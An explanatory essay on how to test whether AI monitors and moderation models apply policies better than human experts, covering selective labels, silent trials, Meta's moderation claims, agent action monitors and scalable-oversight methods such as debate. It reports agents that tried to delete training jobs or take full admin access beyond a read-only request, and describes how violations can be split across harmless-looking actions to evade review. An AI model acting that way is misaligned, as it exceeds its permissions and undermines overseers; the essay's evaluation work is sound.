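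Human readers are bound to do badly on the interval cancers, because these are the cancers that the human screening process failed to catch. The AI's threefold advantage on them therefore doesn't show that it is three times as good overall. For the same reason, comparing a company's monitor with its experts only on the leaks that the experts let through would be unfair to the experts.

### What would a jailed defendant have done?

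The first condition often fails because the decision can prevent anyone from observing the outcome. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) studied American judges who decide whether a defendant waits for trial in jail or at home. The decision depends on a prediction of what the defendant would do if released, and court records can later show whether that prediction was right only if the judge releases the defendant.

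Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists studies that encountered it in lending, hiring, medical testing and content moderation. Using only the released defendants doesn't solve it, because judges may notice things the records leave out, such as how a defendant behaves in court. A jailed defendant may therefore have been more dangerous than a released one with the same record.

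Kleinberg and colleagues partly solved the problem by comparing lenient and strict judges. Courts assign cases to judges roughly at random, so different judges see similar defendants. Suppose two judges each see 1,000 defendants. The lenient judge releases 900, of whom 90 commit a crime before trial. The strict judge releases 800, of whom 70 do. An algorithm ranks the lenient judge's 900 released defendants by risk and picks the riskiest 100 to jail. All 900 were free, so we know which of those 100 committed crimes. If 40 did, jailing the 100 would have left 50 offenders among 800 released defendants. The strict judge also released 800 but had 70 offenders, so the algorithm made better choices than the strict judge about whom else to jail.

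This comparison can test an algorithm that is stricter than the lenient judge, but it can't show what would happen if the algorithm released someone whom even that judge jailed.

The study estimates that an algorithm could reduce crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing crime. Both simulated policies release some defendants whom the judges had jailed, so the estimates depend partly on assumptions about how those defendants would have behaved if released.

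Even if the estimates are right, the judges may have been pursuing other aims. A judge who cares mostly about violent crime may release a likely shoplifter and jail someone less likely to reoffend but more likely to hurt somebody. This judge would look bad on a count of all crimes. Kleinberg and colleagues checked two such aims and found that violent crime would also fall, and that the algorithm could achieve its gains while reducing racial disparities.

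This is a good reply to those two objections, but a judge might also release someone so that they don't lose their job. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes evaluations that give a weight to the harm of detention as well as to crimes and missed court dates. Someone has to choose those weights, and if the law leaves that choice to the judge, a judge who chooses differently from the researchers has not misapplied the law.

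### A blocked action has no outcome

Monitors of AI agents face the same problem because the actions they block never happen. Anthropic reports that its monitor stopped an agent from shutting down processes across about 2,000 units of a computing cluster and deleting training jobs that were using hundreds of GPUs. The damage never occurred, but it was easy to predict from the commands. In another incident, someone asked the agent to set up read-only access to billing data, and it tried to use a role with full administrative control. That role might have led to a disaster or might never have been misused. The monitor was probably right to block it under a rule against excessive access, but no later event can confirm this.

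*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) explains when statistics can fill such gaps. If the decision-maker saw information missing from the data, the method gives only a range of possible results. It can give a single estimate only if the recorded facts explain, apart from chance, which outcomes are missing, and every kind of case has some chance of having its outcome observed.

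The first requirement is easier to meet for a monitor than for a judge, because a company can save everything the monitor read. The second is harder, because if a monitor blocks every transfer to a private email address, the company never learns what such transfers lead to, however much data it collects. The company then needs some other way to observe outcomes.

### Running the monitor silently

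In a silent run, the experts keep making the decisions while the monitor records what it would have decided. *The silent trial* describes this method in medicine, where doctors don't see the model's predictions during the test. Its example is a model for detecting blocked kidneys in infants. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the model's score fell from 0.90 in development to 0.50 on new patients. The new patients differed in age and in which kidney was affected, and the format of the images had changed. After the developers corrected for these differences, the model scored 0.85 to 0.91 in further silent tests.

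A silent run therefore measures how a monitor performs on current, real cases without putting anyone at risk. The British mammography study included one with 9,266 women. At first, the AI would have recalled 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first readers. The researchers had set its threshold using data that were years old. They adjusted it after about two weeks, but the cancers that would show who was right had not yet appeared, so they had to use recall rates as a guide and, in the short run, were still comparing the AI with the readers' habits.

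A company that waits for outcomes can still reach the wrong conclusion, because blocked transfers have no outcomes. Suppose the agent attempts 100 transfers that would each cause a leak. The experts block 80 and let 20 through, and the monitor silently flags 10 of those 20. The company learns that the monitor would have prevented half of the leaks its experts missed. But the monitor may have flagged only 40 of the 80 transfers that the experts blocked. It would then have caught 50 harmful transfers in all, compared with the experts' 80.

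The company could replay some blocked actions in a copy of its systems. A replay would show what a deletion command destroys, but not what a contractor would do with customer records. A silent run also can't show how the agent would react to the monitor. When Anthropic's monitor blocks an action, the agent usually looks for another way to do the task, which may be safer or more dangerous.

### Assigning cases at random

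A company can assign each of the agent's sessions at random to the monitor or to an expert, and then compare how much harm occurs in the two groups. It doesn't need to guess what any blocked action would have done, because each group shows how much harm occurs under that reviewer. The Swedish trial used this logic. The comparison measures the whole effect of using one reviewer instead of the other, including how the agent responds to being blocked.

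The comparison misleads if the company counts only harm. A monitor that blocks every action would prevent all leaks but also stop all useful work. The company should either count the harmless actions that each reviewer blocked or, as in the bail study, compare reviewers who allow the same share of actions. The groups also have to be separate, because an agent in the monitor's group that deletes a shared database would disrupt work in the experts' group too.

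Without random assignment, differences between the cases can look like differences between the reviewers. Anthropic compared real coding sessions that its safety system had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions in which users approved actions themselves and 2.4% of those with the monitor. But the users in the two groups may have been doing different work, and a model graded the harm.

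The percentages also depend on how many sessions the safety system flagged. Suppose each group had 100,000 sessions, of which 63 were seriously harmful. If the system flagged 1,000 sessions in the first group and 2,625 in the second, including all 63 harmful ones each time, the rates would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though both groups had the same number of seriously harmful sessions. There is no particular reason to think this happened, but the published percentages don't rule it out.

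*AI as an intervention* notes that randomised trials are expensive, and recommends using silent trials and careful analysis of existing data to decide which models to test in them. A company could also run a smaller experiment by allowing a small random sample of the actions its monitor would otherwise block. This would reveal the monitor's false alarms directly, but it is acceptable only when the company can undo any damage, so the company could let an agent overwrite a backed-up file but not email a customer list to a stranger.

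### Investigating afterwards

An investigator who returns to a transfer after six months may learn something that neither the expert nor the monitor knew, such as that the "contractor" had left the firm. Investigating later measures how often decisions turned out badly, and it can uncover errors that all the experts shared.

Later outcomes may provide only a few cases to test on. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes testing an early version of the monitor on real dangerous actions that an employee had refused or someone had flagged afterwards. The company found only 52. The monitor missed 17% of them, but with so few cases the true rate could easily be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The collection also leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed, and the monitor may miss those more often.

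Hindsight can also bias investigators. An investigator who knows that the contractor sold the records may blame the expert for failing to foresee it, even if nothing in the file gave a warning. The company should therefore ask separately whether the decision turned out badly and whether it was right given the information available at the time. Only the second question concerns how well the reviewer applied the policy, and investigators should ideally answer it without knowing the outcome.

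### Counting successful appeals

Appeals are easy to count and to misread. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) examines American health insurers that require approval before they pay for some treatments. In 2024, these insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests. Patients and doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and the insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of the appealed denials.

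The insurers reversed about 9% of all denials. If every denial that nobody appealed was correct, the error rate is at most about 9%. If all of those were wrong, it could be as high as 98%. We therefore can't conclude that four-fifths of all denials were mistaken. Even a reversal doesn't prove a mistake, since KFF notes that the original request may have lacked documents that the appeal supplied.

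Reversal rates can also differ for reasons unrelated to the first decision. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* reports more recent reversal rates of 67% for Medicare Advantage and 47% for Medicaid managed care. Medicare Advantage insurers may have made worse decisions, but they may also have faced stronger appeals or more generous appeal reviewers. A monitor that explained its denials persuasively might discourage appeals and so have fewer reversals than an expert, even if it made more mistakes.

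An appeal also replaces one opinion with another, so it is closer to adjudication than to an outcome. In the European Union, users have appealed 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' own procedures. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), the platforms reversed 30% of them. Outside settlement bodies overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed in the first half of 2025. These bodies are more independent than the platforms, but they see a small and probably unusual selection of disputes.

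Most appeals concern something a reviewer blocked. Appeals can expose a violation that a reviewer wrongly allowed only if someone notices it and has a right to complain. Courthouse News reports that one European settlement body examined more than 1,400 refusals to remove reported hate speech and overturned 70% of them. People can see a hateful post and report it, but a customer whose records went to the wrong contractor may never know. A fall in user reports, like the one Meta has announced, could mean fewer violations or fewer people reporting them.

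### How much do 1,000 clean cases prove?

Serious harm is usually rare, so a company may point out that its monitor has handled 1,000 actions without an incident. If each action independently leads to harm with probability *p*, the chance of no harm in *n* actions is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%. For 1,000 actions, this is

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.3%.

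By the rule of three (3/*n*), the clean record is compatible with one incident in about every 330 actions.

Suppose that one action in 10,000 leads to harm when the experts decide. They would have a 90% chance of getting through 1,000 actions without harm, so the monitor's clean record over that many actions is only weak evidence that it does better. Showing that its rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 actions without harm. If the monitor halved the experts' rate, a randomised trial would need about 470,000 actions in each group to have an 80% chance of showing the difference.

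The limit for missed violations is much weaker, because most actions comply with the policy. If 2% of the 1,000 actions are violations and the monitor stops all 20, it could still miss up to 14% of violations in the long run. The rule also holds only if the actions are independent. The company learns less from a thousand actions in ten similar sessions than from a thousand in separate sessions.

Finally, someone other than the monitor has to count the incidents. IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of its coding agents' runs over five months, and that no real conversation triggered a highest-severity alert. The rule of three would put the rate of such alerts below one in a few million. It can't limit the rate of serious misbehaviour in the same way, since a monitor that missed every case would also raise no alerts. According to the article, the monitor did flag every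 interaction that employees had reported separately. This is useful evidence about misbehaviour that employees could recognise, but not about misbehaviour that both they and the monitor missed.

### Good results from broken rules

The main objection to judging by later outcomes is that an action can break a policy and still turn out well, or follow it and turn out badly. If the agent sends a customer file to an auditor without the required approval, it breaks the policy even if the auditor keeps the file safe. If the data-protection office approves a transfer, the transfer complies even if thieves later break into the recipient's computers. An expert who blocked the first transfer and allowed the second would have applied the policy correctly both times.

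This objection is correct for a single case, but over many cases luck should affect both reviewers about equally. If the policy is well designed, violations should also cause more harm than permitted actions. A lower rate of harm under one reviewer in a randomised trial is then some evidence that this reviewer caught more violations.

How much evidence a later outcome provides depends on the clause. Some clauses, such as a rule against actions "likely to destroy data", require the reviewer to predict an outcome, as bail decisions do. One bad result doesn't show that a prediction was unreasonable, but a reviewer is applying the clause badly if the actions they judge safe often destroy data. The rule on customer records depends on whether the office approved the transfer, and a later leak is almost no evidence about that.

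A monitor could also reduce leaks by breaking this rule. Suppose the office approves some transfers, but the monitor blocks them because the recipients have poor security. Customers may be safer, but the policy does not allow the monitor to overrule the office. To check for this, the company can examine the transfers that led to leaks in the experts' group. If most of them lacked approval, the experts missed violations that the monitor would probably have caught. If most had approval, the monitor did better by enforcing a stricter rule than the one it was given. The company might want to adopt that stricter rule, but the lower number of leaks wouldn't show that the monitor had applied the existing one better.

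## What evidence stands behind the claims made for monitors in use?

Since May 2025, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has said several times that its language models apply its content rules better than people do. Meta has the posts, the reviewers and the money to run almost any of the comparisons described so far. But it has published mostly headline results, without the details outsiders would need to check them.

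### Meta's claims since 2025

Meta made the first claim in its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025). It had trained language models on its Community Standards, the rules for what people may post, and was "beginning to see LLMs operating beyond that of human performance for select policy areas." It did not name the areas or say whose performance it meant. It also estimated that one or two in every ten removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes. Automated systems made many of those removals, so the estimate is not an error rate for human reviewers.

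Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) describes a test in which new models detected accounts impersonating celebrities better than Meta's "current automation and human review systems". Because that baseline combines software and human reviewers, the models may have beaten the reviewers, or mainly the older software.

Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (March 2026) reports its most impressive figures for adult sexual solicitation, where the AI caught over twice as much violating content as people did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. A stricter reviewer usually catches more violations but also removes more harmless posts. Doing better on both counts would therefore be good evidence that the AI was better at telling the two apart, if it and the reviewers judged the same posts. Meta does not say that they did. An AI that reads every post will find more violations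 than people who see only the reported ones, even if it judges each post no better.

Another system stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught. The reviewers score zero on these scams by definition, much as human readers do badly on cancers that screening missed. The figure leaves out any scams that the reviewers caught but the AI would have let through.

Meta also said that AI had reduced user reports of high-profile impersonation by 80%. This figure compares the platform before and after a change, so it doesn't show how the AI compares with human reviewers. Reports would also fall if an AI removed every parody account and the account of everyone who shares a celebrity's name. Meta's system considers posting patterns and profile details as well as names, which should help it avoid such mistakes, but Meta gave no figure for wrongful removals.

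In the same document, Meta said that it compares each system's decisions with those of its "most experienced reviewers". But it uses a different standard for deployment, which is that the system must consistently do better than Meta's "current methods of content enforcement". Under that rule, Meta could deploy a system that does worse than the best reviewers but better than the existing mix of software and ordinary reviewers. Meta also said that the new systems cover languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas the old ones covered about 80 languages, but these figures don't measure how accurate the systems are in those languages.

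The broadest claim came later in 2026, from Meta. In its internal tests, language models made 13% fewer errors than humans on average and found 10% more violations, according to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times report. The models had already taken over half of the requests for human review, and Meta expected them to handle nine in ten for some types of content by the end of the year.

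| Claim | Human comparison | Policies and languages | Who decided the right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025: beyond human performance | Unspecified | "Select policy areas"; languages unspecified | Unspecified |
| December 2025: better at detecting impersonation | Reviewers and software together | Celebrity impersonation; languages unspecified | Unspecified |
| March 2026: twice the violations, over 60% fewer mistakes | "People" | Adult solicitation; languages unspecified | Unspecified |
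| March 2026: 80% fewer user reports | None | High-profile impersonation; languages unspecified | Users, through their reports |
| Later in 2026: 13% fewer mistakes, 10% more violations | "Humans", on average | Unspecified | Unspecified |

### What does "13% fewer mistakes" mean?

Infobae's *Empleados de Meta advierten que la IA borra publicaciones por error* (2026) points out that the published accounts of the last claim don't explain how Meta ran the tests, what it counted as an error or which languages it included. Each of these could change what the claim means.

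The definition of an error matters most to users. Suppose Meta's reviewers check posts containing 1,000 violations. They remove 800 of the violations, miss 200, and wrongly remove 100 harmless posts. A monitor that finds 10% more violations removes 880 and misses 120. If it also makes 13% fewer mistakes, the number of harmless posts it removes depends on which mistakes are counted.

| Meaning of "mistakes" | Reviewers | Monitor | Harmless posts the monitor removes |
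|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless posts removed | 100 | 87 | 87 |
| Share of removals that are wrong | 11.1% | 9.7% | 94 |
| Harmless posts removed plus violations missed | 300 | 261 | 141 |

Under the first definition, the monitor wrongly removes 13% fewer posts than the reviewers. Under the last, it wrongly removes 41% more, and it makes fewer errors in total only because it misses fewer violations.

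An average can also hide large differences between languages. Suppose nine-tenths of the test posts are in English and reviewers make mistakes equally often in every language. A monitor that makes 20% fewer mistakes than reviewers in English and 50% more in other languages would make 13% fewer overall (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.87). The same could happen with policies if the monitor does well on common violations like spam and badly on rare ones like threats.

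The size of the improvement depends on how often the reviewers are wrong. If they are wrong in 10% of cases, the monitor is wrong in 8.7%, but if they are wrong in 1%, the monitor makes only about one fewer error per 770 cases. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 10% to 8.7%, Meta would need about 7,900 cases for the monitor and another 7,900 for the reviewers, or fewer if both judged the same cases. Meta can easily afford a test that large, so the number of cases is probably not the main problem.

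The reference labels are a more serious problem. If they contain only random errors, the 13% is probably too low. For example, if 5% of posts are mislabeled at random, a monitor that is wrong on 8% of posts and reviewers who are wrong on 10% would appear to be wrong on 12.2% and 14%. The monitor would actually make 20% fewer errors than the reviewers, but Meta would measure 13% fewer.

A monitor that makes the same errors as the reference labels can look better than human reviewers when it is worse. Suppose Meta tests a monitor on 1,000 posts, and the reference labels follow an outdated reading of the policy on 60 of them. The monitor gives the outdated answer on all 60. A typical reviewer does so on 40 and gets the other 20 right. On the remaining 940 posts, the monitor makes 87 mistakes and the reviewer 80. Meta would count 87 mistakes for the monitor and 100 for the reviewer, because it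 would treat the reviewer's 20 correct answers as wrong. The monitor would seem to make 13% fewer mistakes than the reviewer, when it actually made 147 and the reviewer made 120.

According to heise online, Meta trained its models partly on human reviewers' past decisions in appeals. If the same kind of reviewers also supplied the test labels, the models could have learned those reviewers' habits, including the mistaken ones. Ordinary reviewers may have seen fewer of those decisions, so the test could favour the models even where the appeal reviewers were wrong.

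It is also unclear which model achieved the result. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* dates the tests to the period since March. Meta had been using Google's Gemini for moderation but told staff to switch to its own model, Muse Spark. Two models can apply the same policy very differently, so a result for Gemini would be weak evidence of how well Muse Spark performs.

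### Do Meta's other figures support the claim?

Meta also publishes regular estimates of how accurately it enforces its rules, including precision, the share of removed content that broke the rules. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that people review a sample of removals and label each one as violating or not. Two people may label the same post, with a third to break ties. Meta acknowledges that these people sometimes make mistakes. A tiebreaker does not help when all three share a misreading. Meta has not said whether it used this procedure for the 13% figure.

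In the third quarter of 2025, precision was over 90% on Facebook and over 87% on Instagram. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts it at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of June 2026. The share of Instagram removals that were wrong fell from almost 13% to about 8%, as we would expect if the new models were better. But these figures also cover older software and human reviewers, so the improvement might not have come from the language models.

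A company can also raise precision by removing only the most obvious violations. Meta said that it halved its mistakes in the United States between late 2024 and early 2025, partly by requiring more confidence before it removed a post. That may have been a good decision, but acting more cautiously is different from judging posts better, and precision is calculated without the violations that a cautious system leaves up.

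Prevalence, an estimate of how common violating content is on the platform, reflects missed violations. It is more informative than a count of removals because a system can't lower it just by deleting harmless posts. On Facebook, the prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity fell from 0.10–0.11% at the end of 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026. Meta attributes the drop to language models that closed gaps in its enforcement.

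However, prevalence depends on who labels the sample. In late 2025, Instagram's figure for the same policy rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes this to better reviewer training and workflow changes, which affected how reviewers labelled the samples. This change in labelling therefore moved Instagram's figure about as much as the language models supposedly moved Facebook's.

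Meta also announced in March 2026 that AI would help measure prevalence starting with its next report, and the fall on Facebook appeared in that report. If similar models remove posts and label the sample, they may make the same mistakes. A violation that the removal model misses would stay on the platform, the labelling model would label it harmless, and measured prevalence would fall although users saw as much nudity as before. People can detect this by relabelling part of the sample. Pinterest also measures prevalence with a language model's labels, and Dobi and colleagues include monitoring of label quality in its system.

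### Employees' accounts and counts of removed accounts

On 25 November 2026, The Guardian reported that Meta employees said replacing moderators with AI was causing errors with broad political consequences. According to *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026), a summary of that article, layoffs had cut some moderation teams by half or two-thirds. The employees said that the AI struggles with nuance, especially in languages other than English, and quickly removes legitimate content, while users have few ways to appeal. Meta cited the 13% and 10% figures in response, denied political bias and said that users can appeal.

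Both sides could be right. The employees see individual mistakes, possibly concentrated in certain languages, while Meta is quoting an average. Even if the AI is wrong 13% less often per decision, it will make more mistakes in total if it makes over 15% more decisions than the reviewers did. Staff also told the Financial Times that Meta lacked adequate measures of the models' performance, which Meta disputes. Publishing error rates by language and policy would do much to settle the disagreement.

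The Guardian's article also cites Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks digital censorship. The group recorded 210 cases on Meta's platforms in all of 2025 and, according to several news outlets, 657 in the first half of 2026. Infobae reports instead that the 657 cases were across all platforms, with 514 on Meta's. Even with 514 cases, the monthly rate was almost five times that of 2025.

These are counts of reports, not error rates. They may have risen because Meta made more mistakes, because it removed more accounts that did break the rules, or because more people had heard of the group. Nobody knows how many removals were wrong. Users reportedly appealed in 296 of the cases the group documented, and according to Infobae only 98 of these have a documented reply. That is a reason to worry about the appeals process, but it doesn't show how accurate the first decisions were.

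According to Arab48's *موظفون في "ميتا" يحذّرون من توسّع حذف المحتوى السياسي بالذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026), Meta said that most of the account removals in Brazil followed court orders or election rules. Those removals had little to do with how a model applied the Community Standards. A court-ordered removal isn't a moderator's mistake, even if the order was wrong.

The best-known American case also looks like a different kind of failure. In October 2026, Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, a protest movement opposed to President Trump, during a day of demonstrations. Mother Jones' *Big Tech will not broadcast your dissent* (2026) reports Meta's explanation that an AI tool had been reading profiles and posts so intensively that it resembled a bot, which triggered an automatic suspension. Meta recognised the mistake about an hour later but took longer to restore the account. If this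 explanation is correct, the error came from a rule about suspicious traffic, not from a language model misreading a post.

### The Oversight Board's position

The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, has welcomed the possible benefits of language models but has not endorsed the claim that they beat human reviewers. In *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, written after the March announcement, its co-chairs Aswad, Carozza and colleagues think the models could reduce wrongful removals and improve moderation in less common languages. But they warn that AI still struggles with sarcasm, humour and coded language, and they urge Meta to publish test results showing how the models perform "across different cultures and conflict zones".

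In October, the Board was more critical of how Meta enforces its rules during elections. According to The National's *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement* (2026), the Board said Meta's failures in tense political periods include removing legitimate political speech and leaving up content that undermines elections. The Board thought Meta should have placed the No Kings accounts in its cross-check programme, which would probably have prevented the error.

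The Oversight Board may soon be able to provide more evidence. Its *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) announces a research project that will draw on early, confidential access to Meta's new enforcement system. The Board has asked the public how such systems compare with older classifiers and human reviewers, and how to test and audit them. Its access gives it a better view of Meta's system than other outsiders have, but if the test data stay confidential, the public will have to rely on the Board's judgement as well as Meta's.

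### When human reviewers do better

Other companies have found that skilled reviewers still did better than models. At Pinterest, models matched a single non-expert reviewer but did worse than the company's specialists, and in OpenAI's 2023 tests, well-trained moderators outperformed GPT-4. The same questions apply to these results as to Meta's.

Pinterest scores everyone against a golden set that its specialists labelled, so the specialists may score higher partly because they agree with their own team. Most of their lead may well come from knowing the policy better, but the score can't be used to separate that knowledge from shared habits.

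Pinterest's comparison between models and ordinary reviewers is fairer because neither wrote the golden set, and it is the one in which the people did not outperform the models. To test whether its specialists are better, a company could have them and the model judge cases constructed so that the answers follow from the policy's text.

### Monitors that approve or block agents' actions

Developers of AI agents can build such cases more easily than social media companies can. They can write a command that deletes a database or sends a password to a stranger, and a rule against doing either determines the right verdict. Anthropic did roughly this in its experiment with paid testers, who caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands while its monitor blocked 89%. Anthropic knew in advance that each command was dangerous, so this comparison avoids the biggest problem with Meta's claims, which is that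 nobody outside Meta knows where the right answers came from.

The test's weakness is that the testers were not security experts and had their own work to do while they approved the agent's actions. Many of them may have missed the command because they weren't reading closely, not because they misunderstood which commands are dangerous. Security engineers with the policy open and nothing else to do would probably have missed it far less often.

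A monitor's miss rate also needs to be reported with its false alarm rate. Suppose an agent takes 100,000 actions, of which 100 are dangerous, and the monitor blocks 89 of those. If it also blocks 1% of the harmless actions, it will block 999 of them, or about 11 for every dangerous action it blocks. If it blocks only 0.1% of them, it will block about as many harmless actions as dangerous ones. Users who see mostly false alarms may start to override the monitor, and then its low miss rate protects them less.

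A difference in strictness is unlikely to explain the whole gap in Anthropic's experiment. A monitor that blocked commands at random would have to block 89% of them to catch 89% of the dangerous ones, which would make the agent useless. But strictness could easily explain a gap of a few points between a monitor and a good security engineer, so a test against experts would have to include harmless commands that look dangerous.

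OpenAI's figures for its Codex monitor don't include a human baseline, so we can't tell whether an engineer would have missed more or fewer of the same attacks. The monitor's miss rate rose from 0.7% to 9.8% when the researchers added more kinds of attack. Because the miss rate depends so much on which attacks are tested, comparing the monitor with people who had faced a different set would be misleading.

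Using real incidents doesn't remove this problem. Anthropic tested an early version of its monitor on 52 real dangerous actions, all of which people had noticed, at least in hindsight. Meta's figure of 5,000 scams a day is biased in the opposite direction, since it includes only scams that people had missed. A fair comparison needs cases chosen without knowing whether the monitor or the people had caught them.

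## What happens when experts can no longer judge the monitor's decisions?

Most tests of a monitor need someone who can tell, at least in hindsight, whether a decision was right. But a monitor may eventually decide cases that its experts cannot follow. The simplest obstacle is length. An agent that works for a week could leave a log of 200,000 actions, which no compliance officer will read. An agent can also spread a violation over actions that each look harmless. For example, it might send a contractor anonymised order histories in March and, thousands of actions later, a list of order numbers with birth dates and postcodes. Neither file contains names, but together they would identify most of the customers. Other cases are short but too technical for the experts to judge. If the agent trains a forecasting model on customer records and sends the contractor only the model, a skilled attacker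 might be able to extract records from it. An officer who knows the policy well may still not know whether that is possible.

Consistency tests still work here, because nobody has to know the right verdict, but they miss mistakes the monitor makes consistently. Other tests depend on whether experts can recognise the right answer once they see it. With the two files, the monitor can point to the pair, and anyone can match the order numbers and count the customers who become identifiable. The experts overlooked the violation but can confirm it, so ordinary adjudication still works. With the forecasting model, the monitor may offer only a statistical argument. An officer who can't follow it will accept or reject it depending on how convincing it sounds, so her agreement is hardly evidence that the monitor is right.

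AI judges have the same limit. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) used language models to look for solutions to science problems that reach the right answer by a shortcut that skips the analysis the problem was meant to test. The judges missed shortcuts in problems beyond their own ability, so the number they found is a minimum. Checking each step did not make up for this, because every step in a shortcut can be correct, just as each of the two transfers looks harmless on its own.

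### Scoring assisted judges against better-informed people

Scalable oversight methods are ways to supervise AI systems on tasks that people can't reliably judge unaided. To test one, researchers need cases in which the judges don't know the right answer but somebody else does. In 2021, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed a design that became known as sandwiching, because the AI's ability lies between that of two groups of people. The less expert group judges cases with an AI's help, and researchers score its verdicts against those of the more expert group. The more expert group must not help build the AI assistant, or their knowledge could reach the judges through it.

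The company could give new reviewers an assistant and half an hour for each long log. A senior officer would spend a week on each of the same logs and could question the contractor. If the new reviewers' decisions nearly matched hers only when they had the assistant, the assistant would be working as intended.

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) tested the design on exam questions from many subjects and on questions about long texts that people had little time to read. People who could chat with an unreliable AI assistant did substantially better than the assistant alone and better than they did unaided. The assistant is long obsolete, but the experiment showed that people can sometimes use an AI's advice without copying its mistakes.

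Sandwiching stops working when nobody is qualified to be in the upper group. If the monitor already applies the policy better than the senior officer, her verdicts are no longer a good answer key. Researchers can keep using the design for a while by giving the upper group more time and better tools, or by hiding facts from the lower group, but every result would still come from cases that some person could judge.

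### Critiques that point to an error

One way to help experts is to have a second model critique a decision, pointing out possible faults for them to check. This can work because confirming a specific fault is often easier than finding it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) cites work from 2022 and 2024 in which critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and computer code, although some of the reported faults did not exist.

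A more recent experiment examined what the assistant should show people. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked people recruited online whether 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. Individuals were right 75.1% of the time, and an AI rater that searched the web was right 87.7% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, the majority vote of the human raters was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the AI. Using the majority vote for those sentences added about 30 correct answers, which raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. When people could also see the AI's search results and the passages it had selected, overall accuracy reached 91.3%.

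Seeing this evidence raised people's accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% on the difficult sentences that the AI had judged correctly, and did not lower it on those the AI had judged incorrectly. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to about 85% on the sentences the AI had judged correctly, but significantly lowered it on the others. A company should therefore show its experts the relevant log entries without the monitor's verdict and confidence level, such as "violation, 95% confident".

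With practice, the raters' unaided accuracy rose to 82.7%, and the evidence no longer helped them. Showing them the AI's full output, with its verdicts and confidence, now made them less accurate. Jain and colleagues took their reference labels from high-quality human raters, so the experiment also can't show how the method would work on sentences those raters couldn't judge.

Elasky and colleagues tested whether critiques help weaker models judge stronger models' answers to programming problems and abstract puzzles, which the researchers could check automatically. Adding a critic improved the judges' scores by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of models, mostly because the judges accepted fewer wrong answers, but made no difference in the other two. The critic helped only if it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked its claims. In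 the two unsuccessful pairings, judges did much less checking once they had a critique to read. Rebuttals after the first critique added no measurable benefit.

Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, but a company can test for both conditions on cases with known answers. If its experts just repeat the critic's conclusions, the reviews they sign are only a second AI opinion.

### Debate before a judge

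In 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed that two equally capable models argue for opposing answers while a person or a weaker model decides which is right. They hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than refuting a lie. In a debate about a log of 200,000 actions, one model would argue that the agent had complied and the other that it had not. The officer deciding between them would not have to read the whole log, because each model would have an incentive to point out the actions that hurt the other's case.

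Researchers usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single model argues for one answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises experiments from 2023 and 2024 in which judges did better with debate than with a consultant that had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Many of the errors people made with a consultant arose because it had obscured the relevant evidence. But Elasky and colleagues note that debate's advantage shrank when judges could read the source text. Much of the benefit may have come from finding evidence, which helps when the officer has a long log to review, but not when the case is short and the officer doesn't understand it.

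*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 507 people. Participants chose between two claims about an unfamiliar technology, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In a separate group with a single adviser, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change well within the margin of error.

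Debate improved accuracy by a statistically significant amount, but only to 57.6%. The percentages imply that the debate group had about 92 people, too few to show that 57.6% is clearly better than guessing. A majority vote of several participants reached 62.5%, and a vote weighted by confidence reached 65.3%. Letting participants discuss the debate did not improve accuracy. Experts with accuracy this low could not certify a good monitor.

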